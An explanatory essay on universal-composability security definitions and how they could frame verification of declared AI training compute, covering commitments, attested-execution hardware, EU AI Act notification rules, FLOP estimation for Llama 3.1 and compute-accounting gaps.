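# Ideal-functionality security definitions and the verification of declared AI training compute

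## How cryptographers state a guarantee with an ideal functionality

Universal composability (UC) is a framework for defining when a cryptographic protocol is secure. Ran Canetti first circulated it in December 2000, and cryptographers have since used it widely for systems whose participants do not trust one another. UC centers on the ideal functionality, a description of an incorruptible third party that performs a task perfectly. A real protocol counts as secure if no outside observer can tell whether the participants are running it or handing the task to that third party.

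The task considered here is the compute declaration, in which an AI developer, cloud provider or chip states what computation was run and how much. Laws and proposed treaties call for such statements, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training), and almost all rely on self-reporting. Suppose a cloud provider reports that one of its clusters used N FLOP on a single training run. What would it mean to prove that a regulator can trust the report?

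A compute declaration can contain the correct number and still be inadequate. The signature on the report might belong to a different run, or the provider might show one record to the regulator and another to a customer. The evidence might also expose the model or its training data, in which case the developer will resist handing it over. Anyone listing such requirements one at a time would probably forget some. In the UC approach, one instead describes an honest party who does the whole job, then compares the real procedure with that description. Nobody appears to have published an ideal functionality for compute declarations, though published ones exist for related tasks such as commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware.

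### The real world and the ideal world

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) traces the idea underlying UC to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. The definition compares the real protocol with an ideal process, in which every party hands its input to a trusted party, who computes the results and gives each party its output. In the real protocol, the parties have only each other and a network. The protocol carries out the task securely if any damage an attacker can do to it would also be possible in the ideal process.

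UC formalizes this in terms of interacting programs. In the real world, the parties run a protocol π while an adversary A interferes with the network and takes over some of the parties. In the ideal world, the parties pass their inputs to the ideal functionality F and output what F returns. The attacker in the ideal world is a different program, the simulator S, which can communicate with F only through a side channel that F's author specifies. Through that channel, F may leak information to the attacker or let the attacker influence an outcome. One of Canetti's examples is a simple authenticated channel, which shows every message to the adversary and delivers it only when the adversary allows it. This functionality guarantees who wrote a message, but not that the message stays secret or arrives.

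The remaining participant is the environment E, a program that represents everything outside the protocol, including human users and other protocols running at the same time. E chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker at any time. At the end, E outputs one bit, its guess about which of the two worlds it interacted with.

The adversary also corrupts parties by message. It sends a party a special instruction, and from then on the party behaves as the corruption model prescribes. Martinico (2025), in *Trusted Execution for Private and Secure Computation*, describes the usual models. A passive adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, while an active one can deviate in any way. A static adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive one can choose during the run. Since one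 adversary controls all the corrupt parties, the model treats them as colluding. A security proof for a compute declaration is useful only if its model allows the provider to be corrupt, because the provider, which runs the machines and signs the report, is the party a regulator has reason to doubt.

Write EXEC(π, A, E) for the bit that E outputs after a run of π with adversary A, and EXEC(F, S, E) for the bit it outputs in the ideal world. Protocol π UC-realises F if:

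for every A there is an S such that, for every E, EXEC(π, A, E) ≈ EXEC(F, S, E).

The sign ≈ means that the probability of E outputting 1 differs between the two worlds by a negligible amount, meaning one that falls below 1/kᶜ for every constant c once the security parameter k (which sets the length of keys, among other things) is large enough. All the programs run in time polynomial in k, so the guarantee does not cover attackers with unlimited computing power. Within that limit, whatever an attacker achieves against the protocol, some attacker also achieves against the perfect third party, with no difference detectable from anywhere in the surrounding system.

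The quantifiers are ordered so that S may depend on A, but the same S must work for every E. S must also respond to E during the run. Many older security proofs let the simulator rewind the attacker, running it to some point and then going back to try a different message, but S cannot rewind E. This restriction follows from a small change to an earlier definition of Canetti's. In one equivalent formulation of that definition, the environment acted only before and after the run. Some natural protocols meet the earlier definition but fail when two copies run at once under a coordinated attack.

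### What composition buys

Suppose a larger protocol ρ calls F as a subroutine, possibly in many copies at once, and a protocol π UC-realises F. By the composition theorem, each call to F can be replaced with a run of π, and the resulting protocol will behave like ρ. This means that for every attacker on the composed protocol there is an attacker on ρ with the ideal F such that no environment can tell the two situations apart. If ρ uses F to realise another functionality G, the composed protocol therefore realises G without F.

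Ideal functionalities let people prove the parts of a system secure separately. Pass, Shi and Tramèr explain in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that a programmer can write a system as if it made remote calls to a trusted third party, and ignore the underlying cryptography. Any serious scheme for checking training compute would have several parts, such as signed hardware reports, secure channels and a public log, and a single proof covering all of them would be hard to write and even harder to check.

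A second consequence, which Canetti considers stronger, is that the guarantee holds in settings the designer never foresaw, alongside any number of other protocols whose timing the attacker controls. But the basic theorem requires that π not share subroutines or state with outside protocols, and a chip maker's signing key violates this condition once it is used in a second product.

### The sealed envelope

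A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. A developer might commit to a training log today and open it for an inspector next year, and the inspector would want to know that nobody had changed it in between. In *Universally Composable Commitments*, Canetti and Fischlin define an ideal functionality for commitment, called F_com. It handles one bit b from a committer Pᵢ to a receiver Pⱼ, and a session identifier sid distinguishes one copy of the functionality from another.

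1. On receiving (Commit, sid, Pᵢ, Pⱼ, b) from Pᵢ, F_com records b and sends (Receipt, sid, Pᵢ, Pⱼ) to Pⱼ and to the attacker. It ignores any later Commit message.
2. On receiving (Open, sid, Pᵢ, Pⱼ) from Pᵢ, F_com sends (Open, sid, Pᵢ, Pⱼ, b) to Pⱼ and to the attacker if it has a recorded b, and then halts.

The textbook definition of a commitment requires it to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that the receiver learns nothing about b before the opening. F_com is hiding because the receipt does not contain b. Binding means that the committer cannot change b after committing. F_com is binding because the request to open carries no value, so the committer can decide only whether and when to open the commitment.

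F_com also guarantees a third property that nobody had to specify separately. In some real protocols, B can pass A's unopened commitment to C as B's own, then open it once A has opened the original. F_com prevents this because B would have to give it the committed value, which B does not yet know.

Proving that a real protocol realises F_com requires a simulator that can both extract and equivocate. When the committer is corrupt, the simulator must extract the committed bit from the committer's messages, because F_com has to record a bit. When the committer is honest, the simulator must equivocate, which means producing a convincing commitment before knowing the bit b and later opening it to whatever b turns out to be. Canetti and Fischlin proved that extraction alone leads to a contradiction when two parties run the protocol with no outside help.

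The argument begins with a corrupt committer who only relays messages. The environment secretly picks a random bit b, itself runs the honest committer's program on b, and sends the resulting messages to the honest receiver through the corrupt committer. After the receiver acknowledges the commitment, the environment opens it properly and outputs 1 if the receiver reports b. A completed run in the real world outputs 1, so a completed run in the ideal world must too. In the ideal world, however, the receiver reports whatever bit the simulator gave to F_com at the commitment stage, before any opening. The simulator must therefore be able to work out b from the commitment messages alone, without rewinding.

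A corrupt receiver can use the same simulator to guess an honest committer's bit b. The receiver runs a private copy of the simulator, passes it the committer's messages and sends back its replies. When the simulator produces a bit to submit to F_com, the receiver reads that bit, which matches b with probability noticeably better than one half. In the ideal world, the receipt is independent of b, so no attacker can guess b with probability better than one half. An environment that compares the guess with b can therefore tell the two worlds apart.

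The theorem covers protocols that involve only the committer and the receiver and that finish when both are honest. It holds even under a weaker definition that lets the simulator depend on the environment. UC commitments do exist when other parties help and a majority of the participants are honest.

### Setup assumptions and hybrid models

The solution is to give the simulator something that a dishonest receiver lacks. Canetti and Fischlin used a common reference string, which is a public string drawn in advance from a fixed distribution. In the proof, the simulator generates the string itself, so it can plant a trapdoor in it.

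In the first construction, the string contains a random σ of 4n bits and two public keys. The keys define pseudorandom generators G₀ and G₁, which stretch n random bits into 4n bits that look random. To commit to a bit, the sender picks a random r and sends G₀(r) for 0 or G₁(r) ⊕ σ for 1, where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. The sender opens the commitment by revealing the bit and r. To be able to open the same commitment as either bit, a cheating sender needs a pair r₀, r₁ with G₀(r₀) = G₁(r₁) ⊕ σ. There are 2²ⁿ pairs and 2⁴ⁿ possible values of σ, so for a random σ such a pair exists with probability at most 2⁻²ⁿ.

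The simulator chooses the string as σ = G₀(r₀) ⊕ G₁(r₁), so it can later open G₀(r₀) as a commitment to either 0 or 1. It also keeps the trapdoor for the first key, which lets it recognise outputs of G₀ and so learn the bit a corrupt committer has committed to. In the real world nobody should hold these secrets, and Canetti and Fischlin say this requires full trust in whoever generated the string.

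Much of the later literature also assumes trusted setup. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) uses the same reference-string model. *New Notions of Security* (Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) instead modifies the definition of security to avoid trusted setup.

A hybrid model makes such assumptions explicit. In the F-hybrid model, the parties run an ordinary protocol but can also call ideal copies of F. Canetti and Fischlin used the F_com-hybrid model to build a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier of a statement and reveals nothing else. The prover wants to show that a graph contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through every node exactly once. In each of n parallel rounds, the prover shuffles the node labels and uses F_com to commit to the shuffle and to the shuffled graph. The verifier then tosses a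 coin. If it lands heads, the prover opens every commitment, and the verifier checks that the shuffled graph is the original graph relabeled. If it lands tails, the prover opens only the edges of the cycle. A prover who knows no cycle can prepare for either outcome but not both, and so passes all n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

In the F_com-hybrid model, this protocol is secure against attackers with unlimited computing power and needs no reference string. The hardness assumptions and the trusted string are needed only when a real commitment scheme replaces F_com. The functionalities named before the word "hybrid" in such a theorem contain all of its assumptions, so they are always worth checking.

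### When everyone shares the setup

In the basic model, each protocol instance gets its own fresh reference string, but real infrastructure rarely works that way. Canetti, Jain and Scafuro (2014), in *Practical UC security with a Global Random Oracle*, point out that ordinary reference strings "provide no security guarantees in the presence of arbitrary protocols" that use the same string. Canetti, Dodis and colleagues had raised the problem in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (2007), using deniability as an example. A protocol could meet the strongest composable definitions of the time and still leave evidence that outsiders could use to check that a particular party took part.

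They addressed this by modeling the shared object as a global setup, a functionality that all protocols and the environment can access directly. This is more realistic, but it makes security harder to prove because the simulator can no longer choose the setup or hide a trapdoor in it, so the extraction problem may return. Pass and colleagues encountered this problem with secure processors. One manufacturer's key signs for every application, so a signature produced in one protocol is also valid in another. If the receiver of a commitment has such a processor and the committer does not, extraction is again impossible for the same reason as before.

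The lack of deniability may well be welcome for compute declarations, since a regulator would like evidence that a court or foreign inspectorate can also check. But in a UC proof, transferable evidence counts as a defect unless the functionality explicitly allows it.

Useful protocols are still possible with global setup. Canetti, Jain and Scafuro obtained commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and general computation from a single global random oracle (an idealised hash function) and no other trusted setup. However, *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) proves that, in its model, no secure commitment can use only one round to commit and one to open.

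The framework has also changed over the years. Martinico notes that corrections to basic UC never reached the 2007 version for global setup, and that later work fixed this by recasting global setup inside plain UC. The abstract of *The IITM model* (2020), which presents a rival framework, mentions "several partly severe problems" that researchers had found in the UC model. The approach is still usable, but a claim that something is "UC-secure" is incomplete unless it gives the version and the setup.

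### Games and simulations

Most cryptography in daily use has game-based proofs instead. A game-based definition describes a contest between an attacker and a challenger, with a winning condition for each security property. A commitment scheme, for example, would have one game for hiding and another for binding. Cryptographers then prove that no efficient attacker wins with more than a negligible advantage, usually by altering the game in small steps until they reach one that the attacker plainly cannot win.

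Game-based definitions are easier to state and check than ideal functionalities, and they don't require a protocol to have a trusted setup just so that a simulator can exist. They also tend to allow faster schemes. According to *The Brave New World of Global Generic Groups and UC-Secure Zero-Overhead SNARKs* (2024), practitioners prefer proof systems with stand-alone security proofs, such as the widely used Groth16, because UC security typically adds overhead. The same paper proves Groth16 UC-secure with no significant overhead, so efficiency is now a weaker reason to prefer games. Setup is still a problem. *Universally Composable SNARKs with Transparent Setup without Programmable Random Oracle* (2025) begins by observing that efficient succinct proofs typically need an idealised setup, which complicates deployment.

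The case against game-based definitions is mostly historical. Canetti lists several tasks whose first definitions turned out to be too weak once protocols ran alongside others. Encryption needed new definitions to withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks, and early definitions of key exchange admitted protocols that failed to give secure communication even when combined with sound encryption. Canetti and Fischlin give an example of a failure that no game about a single scheme would detect. Two commitment schemes can each resist tampering when one considers only copies of the same scheme, yet an attacker who receives a commitment in the first can produce a commitment to a related value in the second.

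A game-based definition works well for a single precise requirement, such as that no developer can get an understated total accepted. A simulation-based definition is worth the extra work when the declaration must also keep information secret, or when it feeds into other systems that its designers do not control.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

The most common setup assumption in proposals for compute declarations is a chip with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that runs a program out of reach of the machine's operator. A running instance of a TEE is called an enclave. Martinico describes the appeal of TEEs as shifting trust from the equipment's operator to its manufacturer. This shift is attractive to a regulator who doubts a cloud provider, though it assumes that the regulator trusts the chip maker more.

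Intel's SGX shows how the mechanism works. Ordinary software instructs the processor to create an enclave and loads code into its protected memory. The processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the enclave's initial code and data. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, then cannot read or alter the enclave's contents. To let a remote party verify which code was loaded, the enclave passes a message specified by its code to a special enclave designed by Intel, which signs the measurement and the message together to produce an attestation. The recipient checks the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected, and decides whether to rely on the result. Newer designs such as Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, so developers don't have to rewrite their applications, but this requires trusting more code.

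*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, gives the roles general names. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For a compute declaration, the cluster would be the attester and the regulator would be the relying party. The choice of verifier is open, and in practice it has often been the chip maker.

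An SGX measurement describes the enclave's initial contents. It does not record how long the program ran or how much arithmetic it did, so an attestation can include an operation count only if the program itself keeps one and puts the total in its message. Most TEE designs also exclude physical attacks from their threat model and do not guarantee that the enclave will keep running, since the operator can always shut it down. Cryptographers usually reason about such enclaves using G_att, an ideal functionality that runs a program and signs its output. Pass and colleagues, who defined G_att, state that they do not claim any existing processor provably realises it.

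### A functionality is a specification

UC gives correctness and privacy, in Canetti's words, "to the extent provided by the ideal functionality". A proof compares a protocol with F, but it does not show that F is what the user needed.

An ideal functionality can easily permit behaviour that its users may want to prevent. F_com, for example, lets a committer refuse forever to open the envelope. That refusal could be the main problem for an inspector waiting to see a training log, and the remedy would have to come from a rule outside the protocol, such as one that treats an unopened log as a violation. Similarly, a protocol can perfectly realise the authenticated channel described earlier without ever delivering a message.

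The same problem can arise in the assumptions. In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss cite a protocol that is secure given the ideal model of a TEE but can lose confidentiality when the host can return an enclave to an earlier saved state. The proof is correct, but its premise is false for hardware that allows this.

A functionality for compute declarations can easily omit something simpler, which is hardware that the provider never reports. A scheme could realise its functionality perfectly for every reported training run, and its proof would still hold if the provider had a second, unreported cluster.

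## What a compute declaration says and what a verifier must check

The European Union's AI Act already requires some developers to declare their training compute. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

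The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the contents of this notice. The provider gives its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how it reached the estimate, including any approximations. It has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it learns that the model will. Companies allocate chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they begin pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, which builds a model's general capabilities). If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider does not have to notify the Commission but must keep monitoring its compute use.

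Under this last rule, a provider that understates its compute by enough files no declaration, rather than a false one, so the Commission has no document to check.

The notice does not have to include logs, signed hardware reports or any other record of the run, but the Commission can ask for more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce its powers to request information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that date. But the Commission has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

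### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a "frontier model". In both states, this threshold mainly determines which developers the law covers. The laws' duties concern publishing safety frameworks and reporting safety incidents, rather than declaring a compute figure that officials could check.

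At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further by requiring reports on both training runs and computing clusters. Developers had to report training above 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the cluster requirement as covering those above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 100 Gbit/s. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, such a cluster has about 100,000 chips. An official with both kinds of report could at least have asked whether the declared runs were plausible for the declared clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order showed that such reporting was administratively possible, but that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a party tried to cheat.

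The order also told the Commerce Department to involve cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that these companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who used their services to train a large AI model with potentially dangerous capabilities. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not final in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses text collected in March 2025.

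More recent federal measures mostly control who may use the chips:

- A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes licences for certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers and preventing unauthorized remote access.
- In Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the law firm reports that the administration has attached similar screening and reporting conditions to individual deals.
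- *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, covers the Cloud Security Act, a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November to stop companies from evading export limits through data centers in third countries. According to Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026), some cloud operations will need a licence.

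None of these appears to give cloud providers a general duty to declare how much compute a customer's training run used. Ansari also looks at the UK, where developers voluntarily submit models for testing, and concludes that the UK, the EU and the US all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

### Which operations count

To check a declared total, a verifier first needs to know what it includes. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

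The Commission leaves out several other kinds of work:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests
- exploratory research that helps only by teaching the developer's staff something
- training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer then distills into the new one
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training
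- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

These exclusions make sense for classifying a model, but they make the legal total hard to measure with a chip. A chip can count the multiplications it performs, but a verifier can't determine their purpose from the count. The legal total includes operations that produce private training data but excludes the same operations when they test the finished model. Even when everyone is honest, the chip's count can exceed the legal total because developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again later, and the legal total omits this recomputation.

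The distillation rule also lets a model inherit abilities from compute that its own total leaves out, so even an accurate declaration can miss what the rule was meant to capture. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a parent model and 5 × 10²⁴ on a smaller model that learns from it. The smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate any private data the parent produced for it, but not the compute used to train the parent. Ansari lists distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a run across reporting boundaries among the ways developers might get around compute thresholds.

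### Two estimates of one training run

The Commission describes two ways to estimate the total and lets providers choose any method that suits what they are estimating. The first works from the model's architecture. For large language models of the standard dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, it uses the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments that the model reads). The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for each parameter and token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much. D counts repetitions: in one of the Commission's examples, a developer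 trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which makes D about 10 trillion.

The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second and U is utilization, the average fraction of that peak that the chips achieved.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from 2024, is a useful test because Meta published enough figures to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is

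6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission takes the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the chips' theoretical capacity over those hours was

(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43% in pre-training, which gives 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 10% to 25% more than the architecture-based figure. Part of the gap probably comes from chip time outside normal training steps, such as restarts after failures. The 6PD formula also ignores some of the computation that grows with text length. Assuming 50% utilization, as the Commission does in its worked examples, would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

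The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this allows true values from about 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵. The estimates using Meta's own utilization fall inside this range, but the one assuming 50% utilization does not. This disagreement makes no legal difference for Llama in Europe, because every estimate is well above 10²⁵, but it matters for a model close to the threshold. A provider might honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and send no notice, when the true figure could be 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the permitted error.

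To check a figure from the first method, a verifier would need the architecture and the amount of training data, which developers often keep secret. For the second, the verifier could count chips and hours without looking at the model, but the result still depends on U, which the developer measures and reports.

### Four claims to verify

Even a perfect check of one declared total would not show that a developer had no other runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a verifier would need to establish, using a framework adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a regulator or an independent body. The paper covers only large-scale activity, meaning the use of thousands of high-end AI chips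 for several months.

The declarations they have in mind are far more detailed than the EU notice. Organizations would declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. A declaration of use would include model weights (the values of the parameters), training and usage data, and code, as well as technical records such as intermediate results and chip utilization. The verifier then has four claims to check:

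- 1A: the prover really carried out the declared activity, whether it was training, inference (running a finished model) or a task unrelated to AI.
- 1B: the declared activity has the properties that the rules require.
- 2A: there are no large undeclared uses of the known clusters.
- 2B: there are no large undeclared clusters, either inside known data centers or elsewhere.

The framework separates 1A from 1B because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. A developer might openly declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. For a compute threshold, once the verifier trusts the total, 1B only requires comparing two numbers. 1A also covers non-AI work, which matters because a developer could otherwise declare a training run as a weather simulation.

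If all four claims are true, no large-scale use of AI compute broke the rules. In practice, the verifier has only some chance of catching a violation of each claim. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the easiest route, so the weakest check roughly determines the strength of the whole regime. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster. A better proof of training would then do little to deter a developer who could build a hidden cluster.

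A developer could also cheat by combining several small violations. It could put just under the permitted amount of compute into a misdeclared run and the same amount into an undeclared one, for a total of almost twice the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest lower thresholds for the individual checks. If the overall limit is X and each of the two checks catches anything above X/2, the undetected parts cannot total more than X.

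Not every claim needs all four checks. A developer who wants to show that it trained a particular model with a particular amount of compute doesn't need to account for its other activity. A government that promises that nobody on its territory has trained a model above some limit must also rule out undeclared activity. In the EU notice, a developer makes the narrower kind of claim. But a threshold is useful to a regulator only if developers who exceed it declare that they have, so the regulator also has an interest in the broader claim, which the notice does not support.

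### Compute accounting and the missing one percent

To check for undeclared uses, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which a verifier compares the declared workloads with the capacity of the known chips. They chose chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

The Llama figures show why it is difficult to account for all of a cluster's compute. The chips had a theoretical capacity of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the architecture-based estimate explains only about 35% of it. Most of the remainder is probably ordinary inefficiency, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, but a verifier can't assume this. If a developer could have achieved 40% utilization and claimed 35%, the difference over the same chip-hours would be about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half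 the EU threshold. The verifier would need an independent estimate of how efficiently the declared workload could have run on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list making such an estimate as an open research problem.

Small gaps matter because clusters are so large. Consider 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and suppose that the verifier can't account for 1% of their work. The missing part is

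10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

At that rate, an undeclared run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. That total is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but ten times the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The run would take about 116 days if the hidden work ran at peak speed, and about 290 days at 40% utilization.

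With 100,000 chips, the same 1% is enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in 116 days. The share that a verifier can safely ignore therefore shrinks as clusters grow. To keep undeclared work below 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the larger cluster's peak capacity. The Commission's 30% margin is far too wide for this purpose. On a declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it amounts to 3 × 10²⁵, enough to hide three runs at the EU threshold. The guidelines set that margin for classifying models, which is a different task from finding undeclared ones.

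Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records. They track chip-hours, chip types and power draw to bill customers and run their services, and Ansari rates the use of these records for monitoring as currently deployable. The records don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Each provider also sees only its own records, so a customer could split a run among several providers and stay below a reporting threshold at each. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data. Someone would still have to combine the totals from different providers.

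Network taps and power meters could give a verifier evidence that doesn't come from the developer, but neither would reveal a hidden cluster. To detect hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues look to methods such as whistleblower programs, national intelligence and inspections to confirm that nobody has moved chips to undeclared sites. A registry of individual chips would help, though they do not consider it strictly necessary.

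### Checking without seeing everything

The EU notice reveals little about a model, but it also gives the Commission little to check. The richer declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would give a verifier more to check, but they contain an AI company's most valuable assets, its model weights and algorithms. Lists of clusters are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

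The AI Act requires the Commission not to disclose developers' trade secrets and other confidential information. This may satisfy a company that trusts its regulator, but rival governments are unlikely to accept such a promise from each other. Baker and colleagues therefore want technology that lets the verifier run its tests without taking possession of the evidence.

One option is Confidential Computing, which means processing data inside a TEE. The prover supplies encrypted data and the verifier supplies its tests. Before the program that combines them runs, both sides can examine it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot tested a model's properties, which is closer to checking claim 1B than to checking how much compute went into training. Baker and colleagues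 expect current implementations to be hackable.

A second option is a small cluster that both sides have physically secured. It can take in a large amount of information but can output only a short answer, such as pass or fail.

Limiting the output also protects the prover from a verifier that tries to learn more than it should. A single answer to "was this run above 10²⁵ FLOP?" reveals very little, but a verifier who could repeat the question with any threshold would soon narrow down the exact total by halving the range each time. The two sides therefore have to agree on the program that answers the questions, which questions the verifier may ask, and how often it may ask them.

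### Five guarantees

A scheme for checking compute declarations can offer up to five guarantees, and it may achieve some without the others.

- Accuracy: the declared run took place as described and used the declared amount of compute, even if the provider is dishonest. This is claim 1A.
- Compliance: the run satisfies the relevant rule, under that rule's definition of which operations count. This is claim 1B.
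- Coverage: no large use of compute is missing from the declarations, whether on a known cluster (2A) or a hidden one (2B).
- Confidentiality: the verifier learns the agreed result and nothing more about the model, data or code. In UC terms, the ideal functionality reveals only that result.
- Tolerance for estimation error: the scheme accepts honest estimates while limiting how much a cheater can hide in the margin. In a UC proof, the specification itself has to include this margin. Otherwise the environment, which may know the true total, could easily distinguish a protocol that estimates it from an ideal functionality that always returns the exact number.

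## The standard formal model of attested execution

A chip could help guarantee that a declaration is accurate by signing a statement about the program it ran. The standard model of such chips is G_att, which Pass and colleagues published in 2017. Martinico and Kohlweiss list 20 papers that have since used it in UC proofs. Secure processors differ widely in design, but Pass and colleagues observed that most had converged on running a program in isolation and signing its output. G_att models this service and leaves out nearly everything else about the hardware.

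### The functionality line by line

G_att has two parameters, a signature scheme Σ and a registry of every platform that has a suitable processor. For simplicity, the registry never changes. In the steps below, P is the party making the request.

1. At the start, G_att uses Σ to generate a public key mpk and a secret key msk, and creates an empty table T.
2. On getpk() from any P, G_att returns mpk.
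3. On install(idx, prog) from a registered P, G_att picks a random k-bit enclave identifier eid. It stores (idx, prog, 0) in T under the pair (eid, P) and returns eid. Here idx is a session identifier, prog is the program and 0 is its empty memory. If P is honest, G_att first checks that idx matches the session P is in.
4. On resume(eid, inp) from a registered P, G_att looks up (eid, P) in T and aborts if it finds nothing. Otherwise it runs prog on the input inp and the stored memory, which produces an output outp and a new memory. It saves the new memory, computes the signature σ = Sign(msk, (idx, eid, prog, outp)) and returns outp and σ to P.

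The key pair belongs to the manufacturer, and step 2 assumes that everyone can safely obtain the public key. Parties without a chip can therefore check signatures, but only registered parties can cause G_att to produce them. Each resume call runs to completion without interference, and the program's memory survives until the next call. The platform's owner sees the output but not the memory.

A single copy of G_att represents all such processors in the world, and every protocol uses the same mpk and msk, which makes G_att a global setup in UC terms. Pass and colleagues chose this because real chips work the same way, and most of their surprising results follow from this choice.

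### What one signature proves

If σ is a valid signature on (idx, eid, prog, outp) and no one has forged it, then a registered platform loaded prog into enclave eid, and one call to that enclave returned outp. The platform's owner could not have tampered with the program or its memory.

A program might train a model in steps of 10¹⁵ FLOP, keep a running total in memory and output the total after each step. After 1,000 steps it outputs 10¹⁸. A regulator who has read the program and checked the signature can conclude that the enclave did that much computation. But the enclave also signed the total after step 600, 6 × 10¹⁷, and a provider who wants to report less can send that output instead. The program could prevent this by including in its final output a random number that the regulator has just chosen. Even then, the total covers only one enclave, and the provider may have installed others.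 Attestation is therefore better at proving the minimum compute a provider used than the maximum. The regulator needs proof of the maximum, because a provider near a legal threshold has a reason to understate its total.

The signature does not cover inp, but Martinico and Kohlweiss note that a program can repeat its input in its output if others need to check the input. G_att will sign the output of a program that only returns a number it was given, just as it will for one that counts operations, so the regulator has to examine the program. The session identifier is also weak evidence by itself, because G_att checks it only for honest parties, and a corrupt provider can install an enclave under any identifier.

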